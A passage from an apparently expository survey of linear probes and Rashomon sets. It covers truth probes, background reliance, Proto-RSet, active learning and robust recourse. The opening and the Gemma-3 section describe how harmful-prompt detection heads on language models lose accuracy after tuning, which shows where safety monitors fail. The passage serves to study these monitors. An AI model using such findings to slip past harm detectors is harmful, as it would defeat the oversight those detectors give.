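Heads that are close in angle can detect different shares of harmful prompts. Across 12 models, Llorente-Saguer compared two methods of fitting a head to the same features. The heads were on average 9 degrees apart and had AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.975. At thresholds that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts, one method's heads caught 80 percent of the harmful prompts and the other's caught 71 percent.

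Llorente-Saguer also removed the direction between the class averages and trained a new head. Mean AUROC fell to 0.598 with the largest values and to 0.780 with the last token. He concludes that the information about harm is concentrated in one direction for each kind of feature. But the test itself causes part of this drop, since no head at right angles to the difference in averages can separate the examples used to compute that difference. The same test on the wolf photographs would also show one concentrated direction, even though the animal and the ground each fit the labels.

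Removing the last-token direction from the largest-value features and refitting is more informative. AUROC changed by at most 0.02, so those features also encode harm in directions that the last-token head does not use. Llorente-Saguer leaves open whether the two heads capture one underlying feature in different ways or detect separate features.

### Truth and its rivals

Truth probes are the clearest example of concept ambiguity that researchers didn't deliberately build into the data. A researcher gives a language model statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" and trains a probe to tell the true ones from the false ones. If the statements are all affirmative, several other properties may fit the labels too. For example, the true statements may also be the ones people commonly believe, or the ones that mention two things that often occur together.

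Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that existing truth probes, including some that were small neural networks rather than linear heads, often failed on negated statements such as "Paris is not in Japan". They also argued that a probe might track a property that coincides with truth in the training data, such as being commonly believed.

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false affirmative statements could differ sharply from the direction for negated statements, or even point the opposite way. They suggested that a second feature correlates with truth in one dataset and anticorrelates with it in the other. Probes trained on statements together with their opposites transferred better.

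In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found two directions that separate true statements from false ones. Along the first, true statements lie on the same side whether or not they contain a negation. Along the second, the sides switch for negated statements. A classifier that used both directions distinguished true from false statements with about 94 percent accuracy.

This has the same form as the wolf example. Let g be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p equal g for affirmative statements and −g for negated ones. On affirmative statements, g and p fit the labels equally well. Suppose the network encodes p twice as strongly as g, so its features are (g, 2p). A head along the direction between the class averages for affirmative statements then has weights (1, 2). It gives a true affirmative statement a score of 1 + 4 = 5, but a true negated statement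 a score of 1 − 4 = −3. It classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly, while the head (1, 0) classifies both kinds correctly.

Negated examples can rule out the head that relies on p, but they do not establish that the remaining head detects truth. "Paris is not in Japan" is both true and commonly believed, so it cannot distinguish a head that detects truth from one that detects common belief. An analyst would need statements on which truth and common belief differ, such as popular misconceptions.

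The truth probes that Ying and colleagues tested in 2026 worked better on some new datasets than on others, so a truth probe that works on one dataset may not work on another.

### Accurate probes that may miss their concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear heads on features from a pretrained image network for 148 kinds of objects, using 50 images with the object and 50 without it for each kind. For every kind, some head classified all 100 training images correctly. The paper describes the space of such heads as "enormous" and reports that different optimization methods can reach noticeably different solutions.

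One study tested whether accuracy shows that a probe has learned its concept by training probes without any images of it. The study first trained an ordinary probe for an object such as a horse, then collected 50 images without horses that this probe had wrongly classified as containing one. A second probe was trained to separate these false positives from ordinary images without horses. On real images of the objects, the second probes averaged 74 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary probes.

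The average cosine between the two probes' weight vectors was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the "sink" and "toilet" probes. Some similarity is unavoidable because the first probe's mistakes supplied the second probe's training examples. Those images may also contain parts that resemble the object's, as a cow's legs resemble a horse's. The experiment shows that a probe can be fairly accurate without training on any example of its concept, but it doesn't show how much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from the background.

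In a second test, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random images that did not contain the object. The table shows average accuracy before and after the replacement. *Segmentation probes* learn from outlines that mark where the object is, and *pooled probes* give a feature the same weight wherever it appears in the image.

| Probe | Original backgrounds | Random backgrounds |
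|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Ordinary, pooled | 84.8 | 57.1 |
| Difference between class averages | 80.4 | 53.5 |
| Segmentation | 63.3 | 59.0 |
| Segmentation, pooled | 72.8 | 60.7 |

The ordinary probes lost most of their advantage over guessing, which would be right half the time. The segmentation probes lost much less, but they were less accurate to begin with. Both kinds of probe used the same network layer, so the results show that other heads on these features can rely less on the background than the ordinary probes do. It is unclear whether any head does well on both sets of images.

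### How much of the representation a concept occupies

An accurate probe may track the right concept and still be weak evidence of how the network organizes its features. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) point out that linear probes can be accurate even on a network with random weights, if it has enough features. They propose three further tests.

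*Reverse predictivity* reverses the direction of a probe and measures what share of the variance in the features a linear function of the known factors can explain. Suppose a network has three uncorrelated features with variances 1, 4 and 5, and the factor of interest determines only the first. A probe can recover the factor perfectly, but the factor explains only 1/10 of the total variance. A single factor could explain at most 5/10, if it matched the feature with the largest variance, so this factor reaches 20 percent of the maximum.

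*Spectral concentration* measures how well the factors explain the directions in which the features vary most, after rescaling those directions to equal variance. The third test trains a probe on one kind of data and applies it to another.

In a simulation with 1,024 features, probes could recover two underlying variables almost perfectly from both random and trained networks, so forward accuracy could not distinguish the networks. Reverse predictivity was about 0.2 for the random network, 0.78 for a network trained without a weight penalty, and 0.99 for one trained with a strong penalty.

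Kutluozen and colleagues then applied the tests to DINOv3, a pretrained image network. They generated scenes of people and animals in two visual styles and used the objects' 12 position coordinates as the known factors. The first four rows of the table use the network's single summary vector, and the last two use the average of its vectors for different parts of the image.

| Test | Pretrained | Random weights |
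|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in position that a probe explains | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse predictivity | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse predictivity as a share of its ceiling (one style) | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Average share explained in the 32 leading directions | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Correlation between predicted and true position, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| The same correlation in the other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

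The forward result for random weights depends on the penalty and rose to 0.66 when the researchers tuned it. Even so, position clearly accounted for more of the features' variance after pretraining, though most of the variance remained unrelated to it. On celebrity photographs, pretrained networks reached 28 to 36 percent of the ceiling, compared with 7 to 11 percent for random ones. On two simpler image datasets, however, probes worked better on the pretrained network than on the random one, but its reverse predictivity was lower. Probes were also more accurate on larger versions of DINOv3, even though position accounted for a smaller share of the variance in their features.

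A probe with a low score may still have found the right concept, because a concept may occupy one direction with little variance or lie along a curve that these linear tests miss. But when two concepts fit the labels equally well, a penalty on the weights favors the one that the network encodes with more variance, as in the wolf example with a rescaled ground feature.

### Why a probe fails on new data

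A probe that works on its source data and fails on target data may have failed for one of three reasons. Another head in the Rashomon set might have worked on both datasets. The features may not encode the concept linearly in the target data, in which case no head would have worked there. Or they may encode it in both datasets but in different directions, so each dataset needs its own head.

Two more fits can usually distinguish these explanations. The analyst first trains a new head on labeled target data and tests it on held-out target inputs. If it fails despite plenty of labels, the features probably do not encode the concept linearly in the target data. If it succeeds, the analyst trains a joint head on the source and target data and tests it on held-out inputs from each. If the joint head also succeeds, one head can serve both datasets, and its source loss shows whether it was in the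 original Rashomon set. If the joint head fails although separate heads work, the encoding has shifted. Held-out inputs are essential when labels are few, because a head can then fit almost any labels.

For truth probes, the evidence favors the first explanation, at least for negation, because training on affirmative and negated statements together can produce a head that works on both. If a network encoded only p and whether the statement contained a negation, the four combinations would form the square with labels on its diagonals. Separate heads would then work for affirmative and negated statements, but no single linear head would work for both. Last-layer retraining also supports the first explanation when a new head on the same frozen features recovers the intended concept.

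The clearest shift was in Gemma-3. Llorente-Saguer took a head for harmful intent from the original model and applied it to the instruction-tuned version. Its AUROC was 0.922, compared with 0.979 for a head fitted to the tuned version, and the two directions were 73 degrees apart. At a threshold that flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts, the old head caught only 17.5 percent of harmful ones, while the new head caught 75 percent. The tuned model still encoded harm linearly, but the old head was no longer a good detector of it. In three other model families, AUROC fell by at most 0.01. These comparisons all involve changes to the network's weights, which cannot occur when the network is frozen.

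With frozen weights, only the inputs can change. In the experiment with two visual styles, DINOv3 probes trained and tested within a style predicted position well, so the features encoded position linearly in both styles. The drop in correlation from 0.91 to 0.65 across styles therefore came from testing a head on a style it was not trained on. Kutluozen and colleagues do not report a probe trained on both styles together, so a single head may have worked on both.

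The failures on random backgrounds are harder to explain. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did not train a probe on the altered images, so we don't know how accurate such a probe would be. The segmentation probes did slightly better than the ordinary ones, which is some evidence that a better head was available. But pasting an object onto an unrelated background may also change how the network encodes the object, or make the object harder for any linear head to detect.

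## Narrowing the set with people, labels and worst-case rules

If the frozen features support a better head than the one training returned, someone still has to pick it out of the Rashomon set. A person who can see what each feature responds to can sometimes do this without new labels.

### Removing a feature

Jon Donnelly and colleagues built a tool for this, Proto-RSet, described in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*. It works with image classifiers that compare each new image to small patches of the training images. Each feature is the similarity between one patch and the part of the new image that resembles it most, and a linear head turns these similarities into a score for each class. Proto-RSet keeps the network and the patches fixed, so the similarities are frozen features and the near-optimal heads approximately fill an ellipsoid.

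To remove a patch, the user requires its weight to be zero. The heads that meet this condition lie on a hyperplane, a flat slice through weight space. The part of the ellipsoid on this slice is itself an ellipsoid with one fewer dimension, so the user can remove another patch in the same way.

The other weights change to compensate. In one of Donnelly and colleagues' examples, removing a patch roughly doubled the weight on another. The weights also shift in the wolf example. With a penalty of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.05, the best head gives the animal and ground features a weight of 0.476 each. If the user removes the ground feature, the best head's animal weight rises to 0.909, and the near-optimal heads have animal weights between 0.68 and 1.14. All of them classify the wolf on grass as a wolf, so removing the ground feature resolves the conflict.

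Removing feature j raises the loss by at least

ŵⱼ² / (2(H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ),

where (H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ is the jth diagonal entry of H⁻¹. If this exceeds the tolerance, the hyperplane misses the ellipsoid and Proto-RSet reports that no near-optimal head can do without the feature. Removing the ground costs 0.022, which is within the tolerance of 0.05. Removing the animal as well would leave a head that scores every input zero, at a total cost of 0.476. The user can therefore remove either feature but not both.

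Donnelly and colleagues tested the tool on a classifier for 200 bird species. They added a colored square to every training image of 100 species, using a different color for each, and trained a network that learned to rely on the squares. They then asked people recruited online to remove every patch that focused entirely on a square. The 31 participants whose work they accepted removed 80.8 patches on average. The table compares Proto-RSet with three other ways of removing the same patches.

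| Method | Computation (minutes) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPDebug, an earlier method that retrains the network | 93.7 | +0.8 |
| Set the weights to zero and change nothing else | 0.0 | −6.4 |
| Retrain the head with a penalty on the unwanted weights | 8.4 | −0.6 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 |

ProtoPDebug's effect on accuracy had a standard deviation of 10.4 points, compared with 0.7 for Proto-RSet. Most of the time saved comes from keeping the network fixed, since retraining only the head took 8.4 minutes and was about as accurate. However, this retraining only discourages the unwanted weights, while Proto-RSet guarantees they are zero.

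The study shows that people can quickly correct a known fault, but it provides little evidence that they would discover an unknown one, because the instructions told them to look for colored squares. The researchers also rejected the work of 20 other people who found too few squares or removed more than two patches from images without a square. The remaining participants probably removed some harmless patches too, since the researchers had marked only 27 of the 1,509 patches as clearly focused on a square. The validation images had no squares, yet removing the patches did not raise accuracy on them.

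A second test used photographs of skin lesions. Donnelly and colleagues judged that 10 of the classifier's 21 patches either missed the lesion or duplicated another patch. They removed nine, which left 12 patches and raised test accuracy from 70.4 to 71.0 percent. Proto-RSet could not remove the tenth within the tolerance. When they removed all ten anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9 percent.

In this case, the Rashomon set contained no head without the suspect patch, because the other patches could not replace the information it carried. This does not show that the patch is medically meaningful. If it responds to something that accompanies certain diagnoses throughout the dataset, as surgical ink might, removing the patch would lower accuracy on the test images too. Whether the set includes a head without the patch also depends on the tolerance, which was 10 percent of the lowest loss, and on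 which other patches are available. When no near-optimal head meets a user's requirements, Donnelly and colleagues suggest adding randomly chosen patches, which enlarges the set and may supply a substitute.

### Asking for a label

When no single feature corresponds to a concept, a person can instead label an input on which the heads disagree. Suppose someone labels the photograph of a wolf on grass "wolf" and adds it to the two original examples. The best head becomes (0.90, 0.03), and the photograph's scores now range from 0.36 to 1.38 instead of from −1.41 to 1.41.

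Lee and colleagues use such labels to choose among the heads that DivDis produces. They rank the target inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ, request labels for the top-ranked inputs, and keep the head that is most accurate on them. In some experiments, one label was enough. They also suggest showing a person which parts of an image each head relies on, which requires no target labels.

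Random labels are less efficient because many do not distinguish the heads. If two heads disagree on 10 percent of inputs, it takes 10 random labels on average to reach the first useful one, and 29 for a 95 percent chance of including one. However, people can collect random labels before anyone has trained the heads.

Choosing among K heads takes at least log₂ K noiseless yes-or-no labels, because m labels have only 2^m possible outcomes. Twenty heads therefore need at least five labels. Reaching this minimum requires inputs that split the remaining heads roughly in half each time. If each contested input separates only one head from the others, choosing among twenty can take 19 labels.

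An ellipsoid contains infinitely many heads, and the input whose scores vary most across them may not be the best one to label. With the glare feature added, the wolf in strong glare has a wider range of scores than the wolf on grass. But labeling the wolf in glare "wolf" leaves the range for the wolf on grass unchanged, because that photograph's features are at right angles to those of all three labeled photographs. Labeling the wolf on grass resolves the conflict between animal and ground, though the heads still disagree about the wolf in glare.

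For small decision trees, researchers can list the entire Rashomon set and let its members vote. In *REALITrees*, Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues (2026) weight each tree in proportion to exp(−β × loss), where a larger β favors the best trees more strongly. They request a label for the input on which the weighted vote is most evenly split, then recompute the set. They report that this worked better than using randomly varied trees, particularly when the labels were moderately noisy. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) had already argued that restricting the vote to near-optimal models protects against noise, but left open whether this restriction provably speeds up learning.

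Nguyen and colleagues track progress with the *effective committee size*, the exponential of the entropy of the trees' weights. Weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give an effective size of 2.8, and a value near 1 means one tree dominates. The measure counts influential trees, and this count can differ greatly from the number of concepts. Ten trees with equal losses and identical predictions have an effective size of 10. The researchers deliberately keep such near-duplicates because they treat many near-optimal versions of a rule as evidence for it.

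### The disagreement coefficient

The number of labels needed also depends on how quickly the set of contested inputs shrinks as the heads improve. Theorists measure this with the *disagreement coefficient*, which *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) describes as perhaps the best-studied complexity measure in the field. The coefficient is based on the heads that disagree with the correct head on at most a share r of inputs. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) defines their *region of disagreement* as the inputs on which at least two of them conflict. The disagreement coefficient is the largest ratio of this region's share of inputs to r, over all r above some minimum r₀. With the correct head as the baseline, it is in effect the largest ratio of the ambiguity metric to discrepancy.

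For linear heads without a constant term, and inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the disagreement coefficient is within a factor of 4 of the smaller of π√d and 1/r₀, according to *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014). For small r₀, it is exactly 2 with two features and about 57 with 512. It grows because in high dimensions most inputs lie close to any given boundary, so tilting the boundary slightly in different directions changes the predictions for many of them. With 512 features, the heads that each differ from the correct one on at most 0.1 percent of inputs give conflicting predictions on about 5.7 percent of inputs overall.

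*Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) proves that if some head is always correct and the coefficient is bounded, an algorithm can learn from n unlabeled inputs by requesting a number of labels that grows only with the logarithm of n. This is far fewer than n labels when n is large, but it guarantees little to someone who can collect only a few dozen. For a broad family of distributions that includes the standard normal, the 2012 paper on linear separators gives a bound that grows as d^(3/2), and with d = 512 features this factor alone is about 11,600.

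Limiting the norm of the weights strengthens the guarantee. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) extends the coefficient to smooth losses and shows that, on the sphere, it is at most 2√d times the ratio of the loss's steepest slope to its shallowest. For logistic loss and weight vectors of norm at most B, this ratio is e^B, so with 512 features the bound is about 123 for B = 1 and about 6,700 for B = 5.

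### Queries with pretrained networks

Experiments are more encouraging when a network's pretraining suits the task. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned pretrained networks on small labeled sets and repeatedly requested labels for the inputs the network was least confident about. The table compares this with requesting labels at random. The Waterbirds experiment used the original training images, a few of which have mismatched backgrounds. In the Treeperson dataset, people usually appeared with buildings, and images without people usually contained trees.

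| Dataset | Task | Gain in accuracy over random labels (points) | Random labels needed to match one chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | land bird or water bird | 11 | 5 |
| iWildCam | species in wildlife-camera photographs | 9 | 1.8 |
| Treeperson | person or no person | 2 | 1.6 |
| Amazon | star rating of a review | 1 | 1.3 |

On Waterbirds, most of the gain came from birds on mismatched backgrounds, where accuracy rose by 25 points. The method selected far more of these images for labeling than random selection would have, although nobody had marked them as unusual. The gain also grew as mismatched images became rarer. The method either did not help networks without pretraining or made them worse.

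Tamkin and colleagues suspect that pretraining helps by making features such as bird type and background linearly separable. To test this, they trained linear classifiers on frozen features to identify all four combinations of bird and background. Accuracy was 40 percent with a pretrained network and 31 percent with one without pretraining, compared with 25 percent for guessing. This supports their explanation, but accuracy would be much higher than 40 percent if the features were cleanly separable.

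These results may not carry over to frozen features with complete correlation, because the networks were fine-tuned and some of the first labeled images may already have shown birds on mismatched backgrounds. The method also did no better than random selection, or worse, on tissue images and satellite photographs, which differ greatly from the pretraining images.

A single model can also be confident about a contested photograph. In the earlier example with the ground feature multiplied by 10, the best head's score for the wolf on grass is about as far from zero as its scores for the labeled photographs. A rule that selects photographs with scores near zero would skip this one, even though it is contested.

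Other studies disagree about how much pretraining helps. *Plex* (2022) reports that requesting labels where the two most likely classes had similar probabilities took 20 to 30 percent fewer labels than random selection, depending on the pretraining data. *Towards General and Efficient Active Learning* (2021) found that using a pretrained network to choose images made one standard method worse in most tests on CIFAR-10. However, that study then trained a different network from scratch on the chosen images, and the most helpful images for one network may not be the best for another. This problem does not arise when the heads that choose the queries and the final head use the same frozen features.

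### Advice that holds for every head

Sometimes people have to act before anyone can collect more labels. A bank that rejects a loan application may want to tell the applicant what to change, but the advice can become useless if the bank later replaces its model with an equally accurate one. ElliCE, the method of Turbal and colleagues, recommends the smallest change that would satisfy even the least favorable head in the ellipsoid. It finds the features x closest to the applicant's current ones for which

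ŵ·x − √(2ε x′H⁻¹x) ≥ t,

where t is the score required for approval. The left side is the lower end of the range of scores. (The paper's main text omits the division by n when defining H, but the algorithm in its appendix includes it.) The inputs that satisfy this condition form a convex set, so there is only one closest point. If the applicant's features change slightly, the recommended features move by no more than the same distance.

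Suppose the two features are income and savings, measured relative to the average, and everyone in the labeled data either had high values of both and repaid or had low values of both and defaulted. The best head and the ellipsoid are then the same as in the wolf example. An applicant has an income of −1 and savings of 0.5, and needs a score of zero. If only income can change, raising it to −0.5 satisfies the best head, but it must rise to 0.11 to satisfy every head in the ellipsoid. Advising the applicant to reach 0.11 is more reliable, but it means more than twice the increase. The labels do not show whether income or savings matters, so the set includes a head that uses only income.

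Turbal and colleagues tested the method on neural networks by applying it to each network's last layer. They then checked the recommendations against networks retrained from other random seeds and networks altered by adversarial weight perturbation. The table gives the share of recommendations that worked for every network in each group, followed by the average size of the recommended change in standardized units. FICO contains credit records. The other four methods are earlier approaches to the same problem.

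| Dataset and method | Works for all retrained networks | Size of change | Works for all perturbed networks | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, ElliCE | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 5.06 |
| FICO, Interval Abstractions | 100% | 4.00 | 96% | 5.70 |
| FICO, T:Rex | 83% | 3.12 | 0% | 2.77 |
| Diabetes, ElliCE | 98% | 2.15 | 98% | 3.22 |
| Diabetes, T:Rex | 94% | 2.47 | 94% | 4.18 |
| Diabetes, ROAR | 86% | 1.86 | 31% | 1.86 |
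| Diabetes, PROPLACE | 48% | 2.01 | 8% | 2.01 |

The methods that recommended the smallest changes usually failed most often. Turbal and colleagues also prove that, for linear heads, a larger tolerance always requires a larger change, apart from trivial cases. But ElliCE recommended smaller changes than the most reliable competitor on both datasets. On a third dataset, German Credit, ElliCE and the two competitors tested all succeeded at least 97 percent of the time, so ElliCE's advantage depends on the data. ElliCE was 4 to 7 times faster than T:Rex and 36 to 685 times faster than Interval Abstractions.

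The mathematical guarantee covers only heads that use the same frozen features and lie within the ellipsoid. Retrained networks have different features, so ElliCE's success with them is an experimental result and depends on which networks the researchers sampled.

Advice can work under every head and still be impossible to follow. For a 44-year-old applicant who wanted to borrow 10,127 Deutsche Marks over 48 months, ElliCE recommended borrowing 7,584 marks over 37 months and being 54 years old. When Turbal and colleagues held age and other unchangeable features constant, it recommended borrowing 7,073 marks over about 35 months and having a registered telephone.

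### Abstaining or averaging

A similar rule can decide when to classify a new input. The classifier gives a label if every score in the range has the same sign and otherwise abstains. If the set contains a head for the intended concept, any label the classifier gives will match that head's label.

The share of inputs on which the classifier abstains equals the ambiguity metric for those inputs, so the rule can leave many inputs without a prediction. In the earlier example with 32 labeled images and 512 unstructured features, the classifier would abstain on almost every new image. If the rule required agreement only between an animal head and a ground head, the classifier would abstain on only 10 percent of inputs at a mix rate of 10 percent, but someone would first have to find both heads.

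Averaging the heads produces an answer for nearly every input. But averaging over a whole ellipsoid gives the same labels as the best head alone, because the other heads are spread symmetrically around it. The average can then hide disagreement among the heads, just as a single head's confidence can.

Averaging a selected group of heads can also hide a conflict between two concepts if more heads rely on one than on the other. Suppose nine heads rely on the ground and give the wolf on grass a 0.1 probability of being a wolf, while one relies on the animal and gives it 0.9. The average is 0.18, which looks like a fairly confident "dog" prediction. A rule that sends inputs to an expert only when the average is near one half would not send this one, but a rule that sends every input on which the heads disagree would.

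If five heads use each concept, their average prediction for the wolf on grass is 0.5. A badly blurred photograph can have the same average because every head gives it a probability of 0.5. Reporting the lowest and highest predictions along with the average distinguishes the two cases. Labeling the wolf on grass would help choose between the concepts, while labeling the blurred photograph probably would not.
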